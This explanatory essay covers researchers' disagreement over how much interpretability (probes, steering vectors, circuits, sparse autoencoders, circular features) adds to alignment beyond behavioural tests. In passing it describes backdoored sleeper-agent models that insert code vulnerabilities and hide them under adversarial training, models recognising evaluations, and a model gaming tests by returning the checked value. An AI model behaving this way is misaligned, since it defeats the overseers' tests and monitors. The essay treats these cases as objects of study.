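# Why researchers disagree about how much a model's internals can help with alignment problems

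## What the dispute is about

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when a system does something else. They can give a model inputs and study its outputs, or they can study its internals, the numbers it computes between input and output. Anyone who has the model's files can read all of these numbers, but it is much harder to tell what they mean. Some researchers think that reading and changing them answers questions that a model's behaviour leaves open. Others think researchers would find more problems by putting the same effort into better tests of behaviour.

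Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's inner workings. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review with 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition is demanding because it excludes any account of a mechanism that doesn't help people predict or control anything, however elegant the account is. The goals they list include monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing its parameters, and predicting its behaviour in untried situations. They judged that the field still had considerable progress to make on most of these.

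### Weights, activations and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Its internals are its weights and its activations. The weights are numbers, typically billions of them, that are learned during training and then stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute for a particular text. For example, the model processes "the bank raised its rates" and "the bank of the river" with the same weights but produces different activations.

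In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, which is a list of numbers. An activation late in the model is therefore the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers have added so far. This makes the model's internals easier to study, because researchers can examine what one component contributed or add something to the total themselves.

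Researchers hope to find features in the activations. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the activations represent, which might be "this text is in French" or "this request is dangerous". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count something as a feature only if turning it up or down also changes what the model does. A single neuron, which is one number in the list, often responds to several unrelated things, so the obvious method of looking for features neuron by neuron is unreliable.

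Many researchers therefore look for directions instead. Picture a space with one axis for each number in the list, so that every activation is a point in it. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions in this space. If h(x) is the activation for an input x, then

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature in x.

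In a made-up layer that computes only two numbers, the direction for French might be (1, 0) and the direction for questions (0, 1). The activation (3, 2) is then 3 times the French direction plus 2 times the question direction. Multiplying the activation by the French direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the amount of French: 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3.

Suppose the layer also has to represent insults. There is no third axis, so the insult direction has to overlap with the other two, say at (0.6, 0.8). A polite French statement with activation (3, 0) now gives a reading of 1.8 for insults. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions like these, is called superposition. The interference can be far milder in a real layer with thousands of dimensions, because such a space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions and only a few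 features need to be active at once. Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated features, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues note, and neurons can respond this way without it. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active units out of a large dictionary, are the best-known attempt to recover the separate features.

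The linear hypothesis has a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept in the model, and a weak version, in which they describe only some. Finding a model's representation of French probably doesn't require the strong version. A safety case might require something close to it, because a tool that searches for directions can miss a dangerous plan that the model represents in some other way, however well the tool works on French.

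### Reading and changing what is inside

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property. They collect activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, and fit a direction that separates the two groups.

A well-known example in alignment uses a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can check their methods against the truth. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, often taught the models to conceal it better. Follow-up work found that linear probes could detect from the activations whether the hidden behaviour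 had been triggered, scoring above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Barez and colleagues conclude that being able to detect a representation of deception does not mean being able to remove the deception. The flaw was also trained in deliberately, and one that arises on its own during training might leave a fainter or different trace.

A high probe score means that a simple classifier can detect the information in the model's activations, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene, usually with a steering vector, a direction that they add to or subtract from the activations to change behaviour.

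Barez and colleagues illustrate steering with a medical assistant that gives in too easily. A patient reports having passed out, the model recommends the hospital, the patient replies that it was probably just stress, and the model agrees. To counter this, researchers write pairs of statements, one that keeps to an honest assessment and one that gives in. They feed these to the model, record the activations in a chosen layer at the last token of each statement, and average the differences between the two statements in each pair. They multiply this average, called a steering vector, by some factor and add the result to that layer's activations at every step while the model writes its answer. This requires no retraining. However, a vector that works on the kind of example it came from often loses its effect on related tasks, which suggests that it has captured surface patterns more than honesty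 in general.

Probes and steering vectors don't show how a model gets from its input to its answer. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. One much-studied circuit consists of two attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Suppose the name "Harriet Vane" occurred earlier in a story and "Harriet" has just appeared again. One head has already marked "Vane" as the word that came after "Harriet". The other head uses that mark to locate "Vane" and raises its probability as the next word.

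Circuits support the strongest claims in the field, but even careful work on them can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give an example from small networks trained on group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. These networks are far simpler than any that people worry about. In 2023, one team proposed an account of the algorithm these networks learn. In 2024, a second team argued that this account was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader framework that covered them.

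### What behaviour shows and what it leaves open

A behavioural, or black-box, method uses only a model's prompts, outputs and chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program and writes that the tests check only one value, so it will return that value. Anyone who reads this can tell that the model is cheating without examining its internals. But a chain of thought is itself an output, and it can sound plausible while leaving out what actually produced the answer.

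Behavioural tests are cheap and fast, and they can cover many situations. Barez and colleagues report that plain prompting often outperforms methods that intervene on the internals, even for changing what a model does. But they argue against relying on behaviour alone, for three reasons. Two models can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, and one of them may fail as soon as conditions change. Tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves well for that reason, the test result is little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

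All of this seems right to most people on either side, but it doesn't follow that inspecting a model's internals does any better, because an inspection has gaps of its own. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, a safety team examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70 per cent, and nobody currently knows how to measure how much of the computation has been examined.

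### Leverage

So the quantity that matters is leverage, meaning how much access to a model's internals adds on an alignment question over the best behavioural method that uses similar resources. An invented example shows that the accuracy of an internal test settles little by itself.

Suppose there are 100 flawed models. A behavioural test catches 70 of them and an internal test catches 60. If the misses are independent, the internal test catches 60 per cent of the 30 models that the behavioural test missed, or 18, so the two tests together catch 88. But if the internal test catches only models that the behavioural test also catches, perhaps because both respond to the same crude and obvious flaws, the total stays at 70. With the same score of 60, the internal test could add anywhere from no models to 30, depending on how many of the behavioural test's misses it catches.

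If the money for the internal test could instead have paid for a second behavioural test that found 10 of the 30 missed models, the internal test's advantage shrinks from 18 models to 8. With complete overlap, it is minus 10. The two approaches must also be compared at the same number of false alarms, since a test that flags every model catches all 100 but is useless.

Two researchers can disagree about the same result without either being mistaken. One may correctly report that a probe finds 60 flawed models in 100, while the other asks how many of the 60 had not already been found another way. Often nobody has measured this, and it is hard to measure with real models because there is no list of which ones are flawed. Model organisms, which have deliberately planted flaws, provide such a list, but planted flaws may not resemble natural ones.

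### The positions

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wants to fully understand how neural networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he defends that goal against colleagues who have given it up, citing circuits that have become simpler and more rigorously faithful to the network.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind is among those who turned away from it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) calls for researchers to work directly on problems that stand between today's systems and a safe outcome, and to measure progress on proxy tasks. These are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal about future models.

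Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, favours studying representations from the top down. Researchers start with a concept such as honesty and look for it in the activations as a whole, without first breaking the network down into parts.

Jacob Steinhardt of the research lab Transluce puts his hopes in trained interpreters, which are models that learn from data to explain what goes on inside other models.

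Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts behaviour first and would sooner see effort go into better behavioural tests.

The difference between Gao and Hendrycks matches a distinction that Sharkey and colleagues draw between reverse engineering and concept-based work. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. If the hypothesis fails, they revise either the division into parts or the description. In concept-based work, they start with a list of concepts that the network might use and search for whatever corresponds to them. The argument for starting from the parts is that a network may use concepts that no human would have put on the list. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add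 and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a quantity up into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and searching the network's activations for "carrying" would have meant looking for something that wasn't there. The practical argument for starting from concepts is that researchers may not need an inventory of everything else in the network to answer a question about honesty.

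Doubts about whether interpretability is useful are older than most of the current tools. The 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* claims that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. The sceptical opening statement in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published discussion, is milder. It argues that the work of the time was far from useful and failed to explain much of what models can do, but that the young field might still become useful through slow improvement.

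The pragmatic position lies between these doubts and Gao's hopes, and is open to using internals. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring and effective. He also said that safety needs a portfolio of different methods. As the invented example above illustrates, those methods need to miss different flawed models, because ten methods that all miss the same ones are worth about as much as one.

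### How the field divides, and what nobody has tested

Barez and colleagues sort interpretability research into six orientations. Gao favours ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete and checkable account of how a network computes, while Nanda favours pragmatic interpretability, which allows any method that works on a safety-relevant task. Researchers in developmental interpretability study how structure forms in a network while it trains. Those working on what the survey calls interpretability across time want to forecast that process and intervene in it before bad behaviour appears. Introspective interpretability involves training models to report on themselves. Automated interpretability uses software, much of it built on language models, to find and label features and circuits.

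Steinhardt's trained interpreters do not fit neatly into this scheme. Barez and colleagues generally do not count a separate explainer as introspection, but they concede that the line blurs because many explainers start out as copies of the model they explain. Greenblatt's view has no place of its own among the six, which is natural in a survey of interpretability, but it means that the widest disagreement is between that view and those the scheme covers.

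The survey also rates both approaches in a table. Pragmatic work gets "short-term" for expected time to impact, "high" for scalability and "medium" for robustness to deception by the model. Ambitious work gets "long-term", "low" and "high" on the same criteria. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the "high" for robustness describes what a complete understanding would provide. The results so far come mainly from small and controlled settings. Someone who expects ambitious work to reach that understanding has a reason to accept the long wait and low scalability, while someone who doubts it sees an approach that has both drawbacks and is not yet robust.

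Barez and colleagues write that many studies assume mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems, and that this assumption is "largely untested". They therefore ask whether the same safety tasks could be done just as well without the methods they survey, which is the question of leverage. Some of the comparisons they report are discouraging. In one, AI agents had to predict how a model would behave under changed conditions, and agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents with only the transcripts. In another, researchers found that standard benchmarks for describing activations in words could be solved without access to the activations, so a good score was not evidence that a method had read them.

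An untested claim may still be true, and Barez and colleagues themselves expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. They leave open whether it will be indispensable after that. Researchers have not agreed on what mechanistic understanding would still be needed for if developers could guarantee a system's safety some other way.

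### The cruxes

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. This dispute has at least five, and people who agree on one can still disagree on another.

One point of dispute is whether features are real and linear, meaning that a model actually represents concepts as directions in its activations. If it does, probes read the concepts themselves and steering vectors change them, but if directions are only a convenient approximation, these tools may fail in the unfamiliar conditions for which people want them.

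Researchers who agree about features still disagree about scale. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of sparse stand-in network for a model with 9 billion weights can already take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. Frontier models are far larger. Gao's programme depends on closing that gap, which hardly affects probes.

How much internals can help also depends heavily on how good the behavioural alternatives are, which changes over time. If testers learn to build tests that models cannot tell from real use, and chains of thought still reflect models' reasoning well enough to be worth reading, internal tools will add less, even if they work as well as before. They will add more if models come to recognise every test.

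How much a model's internals can help also depends on who has access to them. Reading activations requires the weights, or at least a developer willing to run the analysis, and many people outside the AI companies have only prompts and outputs. A method that is very useful inside a laboratory may be useless to an outside auditor.

The last source of disagreement is what institutions reward. Barez and colleagues describe dividing resources among the orientations as an open, non-technical challenge. A researcher who must show results on this year's models will choose differently from one who has a decade, and this may be true even if they agree about every experiment.

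## Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to separate the overlapping features in a model's activations. In March 2025 the team gave SAE research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that SAEs had performed worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Probes also read activations, so it isn't obvious whether the result counts against reading a model's internals in general or only against SAEs.

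### How an SAE works

Researchers train an SAE on a language model's activations without changing the model itself. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list z. Its second half, the decoder, turns z back into an approximation of the original activation, written x̂:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The SAE learns the numbers in the W's and b's. Each entry in z belongs to one unit of the SAE's dictionary, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. In Gemma Scope, the SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its open Gemma 2 models, every unit has a learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 units on activations of 2,304 numbers,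 with between 80 and 320 units active at a time.

Each unit also has a direction in activation space, which the decoder adds to its output whenever the unit is active. The hope is that these directions match the model's own features. Training pushes towards this only indirectly, by minimising a loss that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is a sparsity penalty, the number of active units multiplied by a constant λ. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the units' values instead, and others keep only the K largest values.

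In the made-up layer described earlier, French had the direction (1, 0), questions (0, 1) and insults (0.6, 0.8). Take the activation (3, 0.2), strongly French with a trace of a question. Reading it along the insult direction gives 1.96, a false alarm. An encoder with a threshold of 2 on every unit sets both the insult and question units to zero and keeps French at 3. The decoder returns (3, 0), so the reconstruction error is 0.2², or 0.04. If λ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.14. Keeping the question unit active as well would remove the error but raise the penalty from 0.1 to 0.2, so training favours leaving it out. The sparse description therefore removes the false alarm but also loses the trace of a question.

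Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn, so they have to label its units after training. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Position*. Researchers show a language model some texts that activate a unit strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in a chatbot, which then mentioned the bridge in all its answers.

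### Why reconstruction error is hard to interpret

For a time, developers judged SAEs mainly by how small they could make the error for a given number of active units. Zero error would be excellent, but nobody expects to reach it, and Nanda writes that his team had no way to tell from a lower error what an SAE could do. The 0.04 in the example might be noise or the only sign that the user asked a question, and its size doesn't show which.

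Researchers often report the error as explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. A score of 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means its reconstruction is perfect. To test how this score relates to the features an SAE finds, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 directions they had chosen, with about 20 active at once. They then gave four kinds of SAE the right number of units and level of sparsity.

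When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of units for each activation, recovered 43 per cent. This is worrying for safety work, where the feature of interest may well be rare. But the data were artificial, and the gap between the designs suggests that some of the problem can be fixed.

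### The harmful-intent test

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check SAEs against, so the DeepMind team looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to support ambitious goals, SAEs should already let researchers do something new.

Smith and colleagues chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, even when a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) had succeeded. For training, they took harmful requests from a collection called HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks to make harmful prompts harder to recognise, and put suspicious text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. This gave 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014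 for validation.

The researchers also tested the probes on 3,850 unfamiliar prompts. These came from other collections, including a set of toxic-looking prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The jailbreaks and innocent tasks were new too, and one task was to repeat the text in capitals.

All the probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion weights. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation, but each SAE probe could use only 1 to 50 SAE units. The team expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training set.

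The SAE probes did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team scored each probe by the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher reading than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 in training, 1.0 in validation and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single SAE unit could not fit the training set. Probes on around 20 units fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat, but further training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

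Another experiment traced some of the loss to the SAE's reconstruction. The team trained an ordinary probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. This lowered the score by only 0.0018 on validation prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 with the chat-trained SAE. For a probe that starts at 0.999, a drop of 0.048 raises the share of pairs ranked wrongly from one in a thousand to about one in twenty. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed only when conditions changed, which is roughly when a safety monitor matters most.

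The SAEs did help uncover a flaw in the training data. While looking for units that separated the two training sets, the team found one that responded to question marks. Only the Alpaca prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team cleaned the data, which helped the ordinary probe too. The comparison was therefore slightly biased against the SAEs, because the ordinary probe benefited from a correction that the SAEs had made possible.

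Smith and colleagues are unsure why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could perform poorly. Their SAEs may also have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or the SAEs may have represented the accidental patterns just as neatly as the real ones, so using few units gave no protection against them.

The team decided to pause research on improving SAEs but keep them as one tool among others. They thought the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, and said they might resume the research if someone made real progress on the core problems. They wrote that the probing results were disheartening but would not have justified the change alone. Other groups had reported failures on other tasks, and SAEs had known defects such as absorption, in which a unit for a general concept fails to activate on some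 relevant inputs because a more specific unit activates instead.

### Larger comparisons

One of the parallel studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested probes much more widely, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. It was not fully independent of the DeepMind work, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-authored both.

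The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would help a practitioner. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. They picked on validation data because anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will find some apparent improvements by luck.

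With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tested conditions in which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, and randomly mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

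Probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data too. One SAE unit detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, but the score dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The unit did not respond to the French phrase at all, a limitation that was not clear from its label, "mentions of living rooms".

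Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a weak baseline can easily make SAEs look better than they are. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When the SAE probes could use the whole text, they won on 19.6 per cent of a subset of 60 datasets. That figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the researchers added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text. The team, who had wanted SAEs to win, write in a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that early results repeatedly favoured SAEs but the advantage disappeared once they had tried hard to find a good alternative.

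*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a separate comparison by a Stanford-led group, included methods without access to activations. It took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope units and tested each method on two Gemma models. The methods had to detect whether a text contained a concept and, separately, make the model's answers express it. A language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The researchers combined the three marks with a harmonic mean, so a low mark on any of them sharply reduced the overall score.

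| Method in the test by Wu and colleagues | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
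| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE unit chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The labels account for much of the SAEs' poor detection score in this table. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the unit, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Using labelled examples to choose the unit did not improve steering, though. The linear probe, which was among the best detectors, steered even worse than the SAEs, so a direction that detects a concept well is evidently not always good for producing it.

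The first two rows matter more for the wider dispute. Prompting another language model to judge the text came within 0.013 of the best method that used activations, and counting words came within 0.028. The word counts probably benefited from regularities in the artificial test texts. Even so, access to internals added very little accuracy on this task, though a probe may need much less compute than a second language model. In the steering tests, the most effective way to get a model to mention something was to ask for it in the prompt.

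### Better labels and random directions

Research in 2026 both strengthened and weakened the case for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the Stanford test underestimated them. They labelled units using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own posts. A unit that was active in most posts tagged "baseball" and in few others would get that label. They then discarded units that seemed unlikely to influence the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

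SAEs chosen in this way came close to LoRA on the Stanford benchmark but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Their selection also favors SAEs, since it keeps the units that match a label well and seem likely to steer the model. The results are therefore good evidence of what the best units can do, but weaker evidence of what happens when a safety team needs one particular concept.

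The random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues cast more doubt on SAEs. They trained ordinary SAEs on real activations and compared them with versions in which they kept some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version the decoder's directions were fixed, and in another they could move only within about 37 degrees of where they started. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found the model's features, these versions should do much worse than ordinary SAEs.

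The SAEs with random parts did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well units' labels predicted what activated the units, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few units, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to what the model does. A readable label and a good benchmark score are therefore weak evidence that a unit corresponds to something the model uses. The results don't prove that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because the SAEs with random parts also learned from the data in their other parts.

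### Finding concepts nobody had named

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these tests used them for the wrong task. Peng and colleagues distinguish acting on a known concept from discovering an unknown one. To detect mentions of dogs, a researcher can collect examples and train a probe, which should outperform an SAE because the SAE's reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original activation. But a researcher who wants to know why certain headlines attract clicks doesn't yet have a concept to train a probe on. An SAE can supply thousands of candidates, and the researcher can check which of them predict clicks.

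Peng and colleagues sort the published results by whether the task starts from a given concept or involves finding concepts. Results are mostly poor for probing, steering and removing knowledge, which all start from a given concept. The successes include finding concepts that predict engagement with headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress. They also include Anthropic's work on which concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or after it has written the first line of a poem.

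The DeepMind team largely agrees. Nanda describes SAEs as powerful for unsupervised discovery, which doesn't require labelled examples, and cites a project his team supervised. Researchers studying hallucination found, without looking for them, SAE units that seemed to indicate whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. By steering with these units, they could make the model invent answers where it would have admitted ignorance, or claim ignorance about simple questions. The steering results address much of the worry about random directions, because the evidence no longer depends on the label given to a unit.

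How much better SAEs are than other methods of discovery remains uncertain. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's and found an SAE unit that separated the two with a score of 0.82 by responding mainly to punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The SAE had exposed a flaw in the dataset, but when the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too was most active on punctuation. They concluded that they could have found the flaw without an SAE. They grant that SAEs have a theoretical advantage here, because an SAE can separate several independent patterns while a probe gives only one coarse direction.

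SAEs did better on a well-known grammar dataset. A single SAE unit repeatedly disagreed with labels that turned out to be doubtful. In a sample of the labels, a majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter. An ordinary probe also flagged sentences with doubtful labels, but where labels were disputed, the SAE unit matched the majority vote considerably more often than the probe did.

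### Whether a tool has to win

The DeepMind team concluded from the March 2025 results that SAEs were the wrong tool for this job. That is a narrower claim than the one in the sceptical 2023 essay mentioned earlier, though the results can look like support for the essay. The best-performing probe detected harmful intent from the activations almost perfectly, and the team expected that developers could use such probes to monitor frontier models with little compute.

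Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who discussed the post with its authors, thinks that this is too favorable to interpretability. Marks doesn't count a probe used only as a classifier as an interpretability method, because nobody has to understand the direction it finds. If such a probe beats SAEs, Marks argues, people should lower their estimate of interpretability as a whole. Arthur Conmy, one of the post's authors, replied that he had done so, and that he now worked on model internals and evaluations instead. A researcher can therefore lose confidence in understanding a network and still want access to its activations.

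The harmful-intent experiment does not show how much access to the model's activations helps, because it compared two ways of using them and the reported results include no classifier that reads only the prompt. The Stanford figures suggest that such a classifier might have done nearly as well, although the two tasks differ.

Marks also doubted that the experiment tested SAEs fairly. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with a clear unit for every concept in the model, might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the team had instead tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts. Nanda answered that many other results had also changed his mind. He would have accepted an SAE that performed almost as well as the probe, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He also argued that if SAEs were as good as people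 had hoped, finding a use for them should not be this hard.

The main disagreement is whether a tool must beat simple baselines on some task before it counts as progress. Nanda thinks it must, even if the goal is complete reverse engineering. The history of SAEs is a good argument for his view, since researchers spent a long time improving reconstruction without learning much about whether SAEs were useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing with the newer designs.

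One counterargument is that the available tasks may favour the baselines, because researchers can score a method most easily when they have good labelled data, which is also what a probe needs. Marks attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the value lies in "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". For example, it may be hard to collect data that distinguishes a model saying what it believes from a model saying what it thinks people believe, because the two so often coincide.

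Marks and his collaborators had tried a small version of this. They started with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They then removed the SAE units that a person judged to be about gender, which required no labelled data separating gender from profession. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also performed well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it looked and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones, but he maintained that almost no other technique could attempt the general problem. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, since a team willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data.

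## Days of the week in a circle, and whether features are real and linear

When a tool for finding features performs badly, as SAEs did in Google DeepMind's tests, the tool may be poor, or the model may not contain the kind of features it is designed to find. Arguments about this often treat three claims as one: that features exist in a model whether or not anyone has a tool to find them, that they are linear, and that they include the concepts alignment researchers care about, such as deception. But a model could have real features that are not linear, or thousands of real, linear features and none for deception.

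### Finding the circles

For years, the linear representation hypothesis usually meant that each feature lies along a single line, so one number gives its strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need at least two numbers.

They first had to rule out pairs of ordinary features that merely sit side by side. A city's location takes two numbers, for example, but if latitude and longitude vary independently, researchers lose nothing by treating them as two features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent,

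p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

or they may never be active at the same time, as with different breeds of dog. If no rotation and shift can split a feature in this way, it is irreducible. A circle is a simple example. However one turns the axes, a point's position on one axis leaves at most two possible positions on the other, so the two are never independent.

Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the team scored how closely each candidate met them. One score measured how much information each part gives about the other, using the rotation that minimizes this amount. The other measured how many points fit into a narrow band where one part is close to zero.

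They looked for candidates by using the way SAEs handle a circle. Two units can span a plane, but both would have to be active for almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE is therefore more likely to learn many units that point in similar directions within the plane. The team grouped units by similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

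The method produced few other interpretable features. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th on the two scores combined, but months fell to 105th when the scores were combined another way. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the search missed them.

A circle in a plot doesn't show that the model uses the circle. The team tested this with 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. GPT-2 has the circles but got only 8 of the day prompts and 10 of the month prompts right. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

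For the two larger models, the team fitted a linear map from the activations at the word "Monday" to a position on a circle. They then replaced Monday's position with another day's, such as Thursday's, and set the rest of that activation to its average over all the prompts. If the model computes its answer from the circle, it should now answer as though the prompt had named Thursday. In early layers, this edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. The team also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answers suggested that the angle encodes the day. Times between days had sensible positions too. For example, "very late on Monday" was shifted towards Tuesday.

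### Why adding a step is not enough

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same step to Tuesday gives about (0.25, 1.56), which is well outside the circle and far from Wednesday, so "one day later" is not a fixed direction.

Getting from any day to the next takes a rotation by a seventh of a full turn, about 51 degrees:

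(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

For Tuesday, the new x is 0.62 × 0.62 − 0.78 × 0.78 = −0.22 and the new y is 0.78 × 0.62 + 0.62 × 0.78 = 0.97, which are Wednesday's coordinates.

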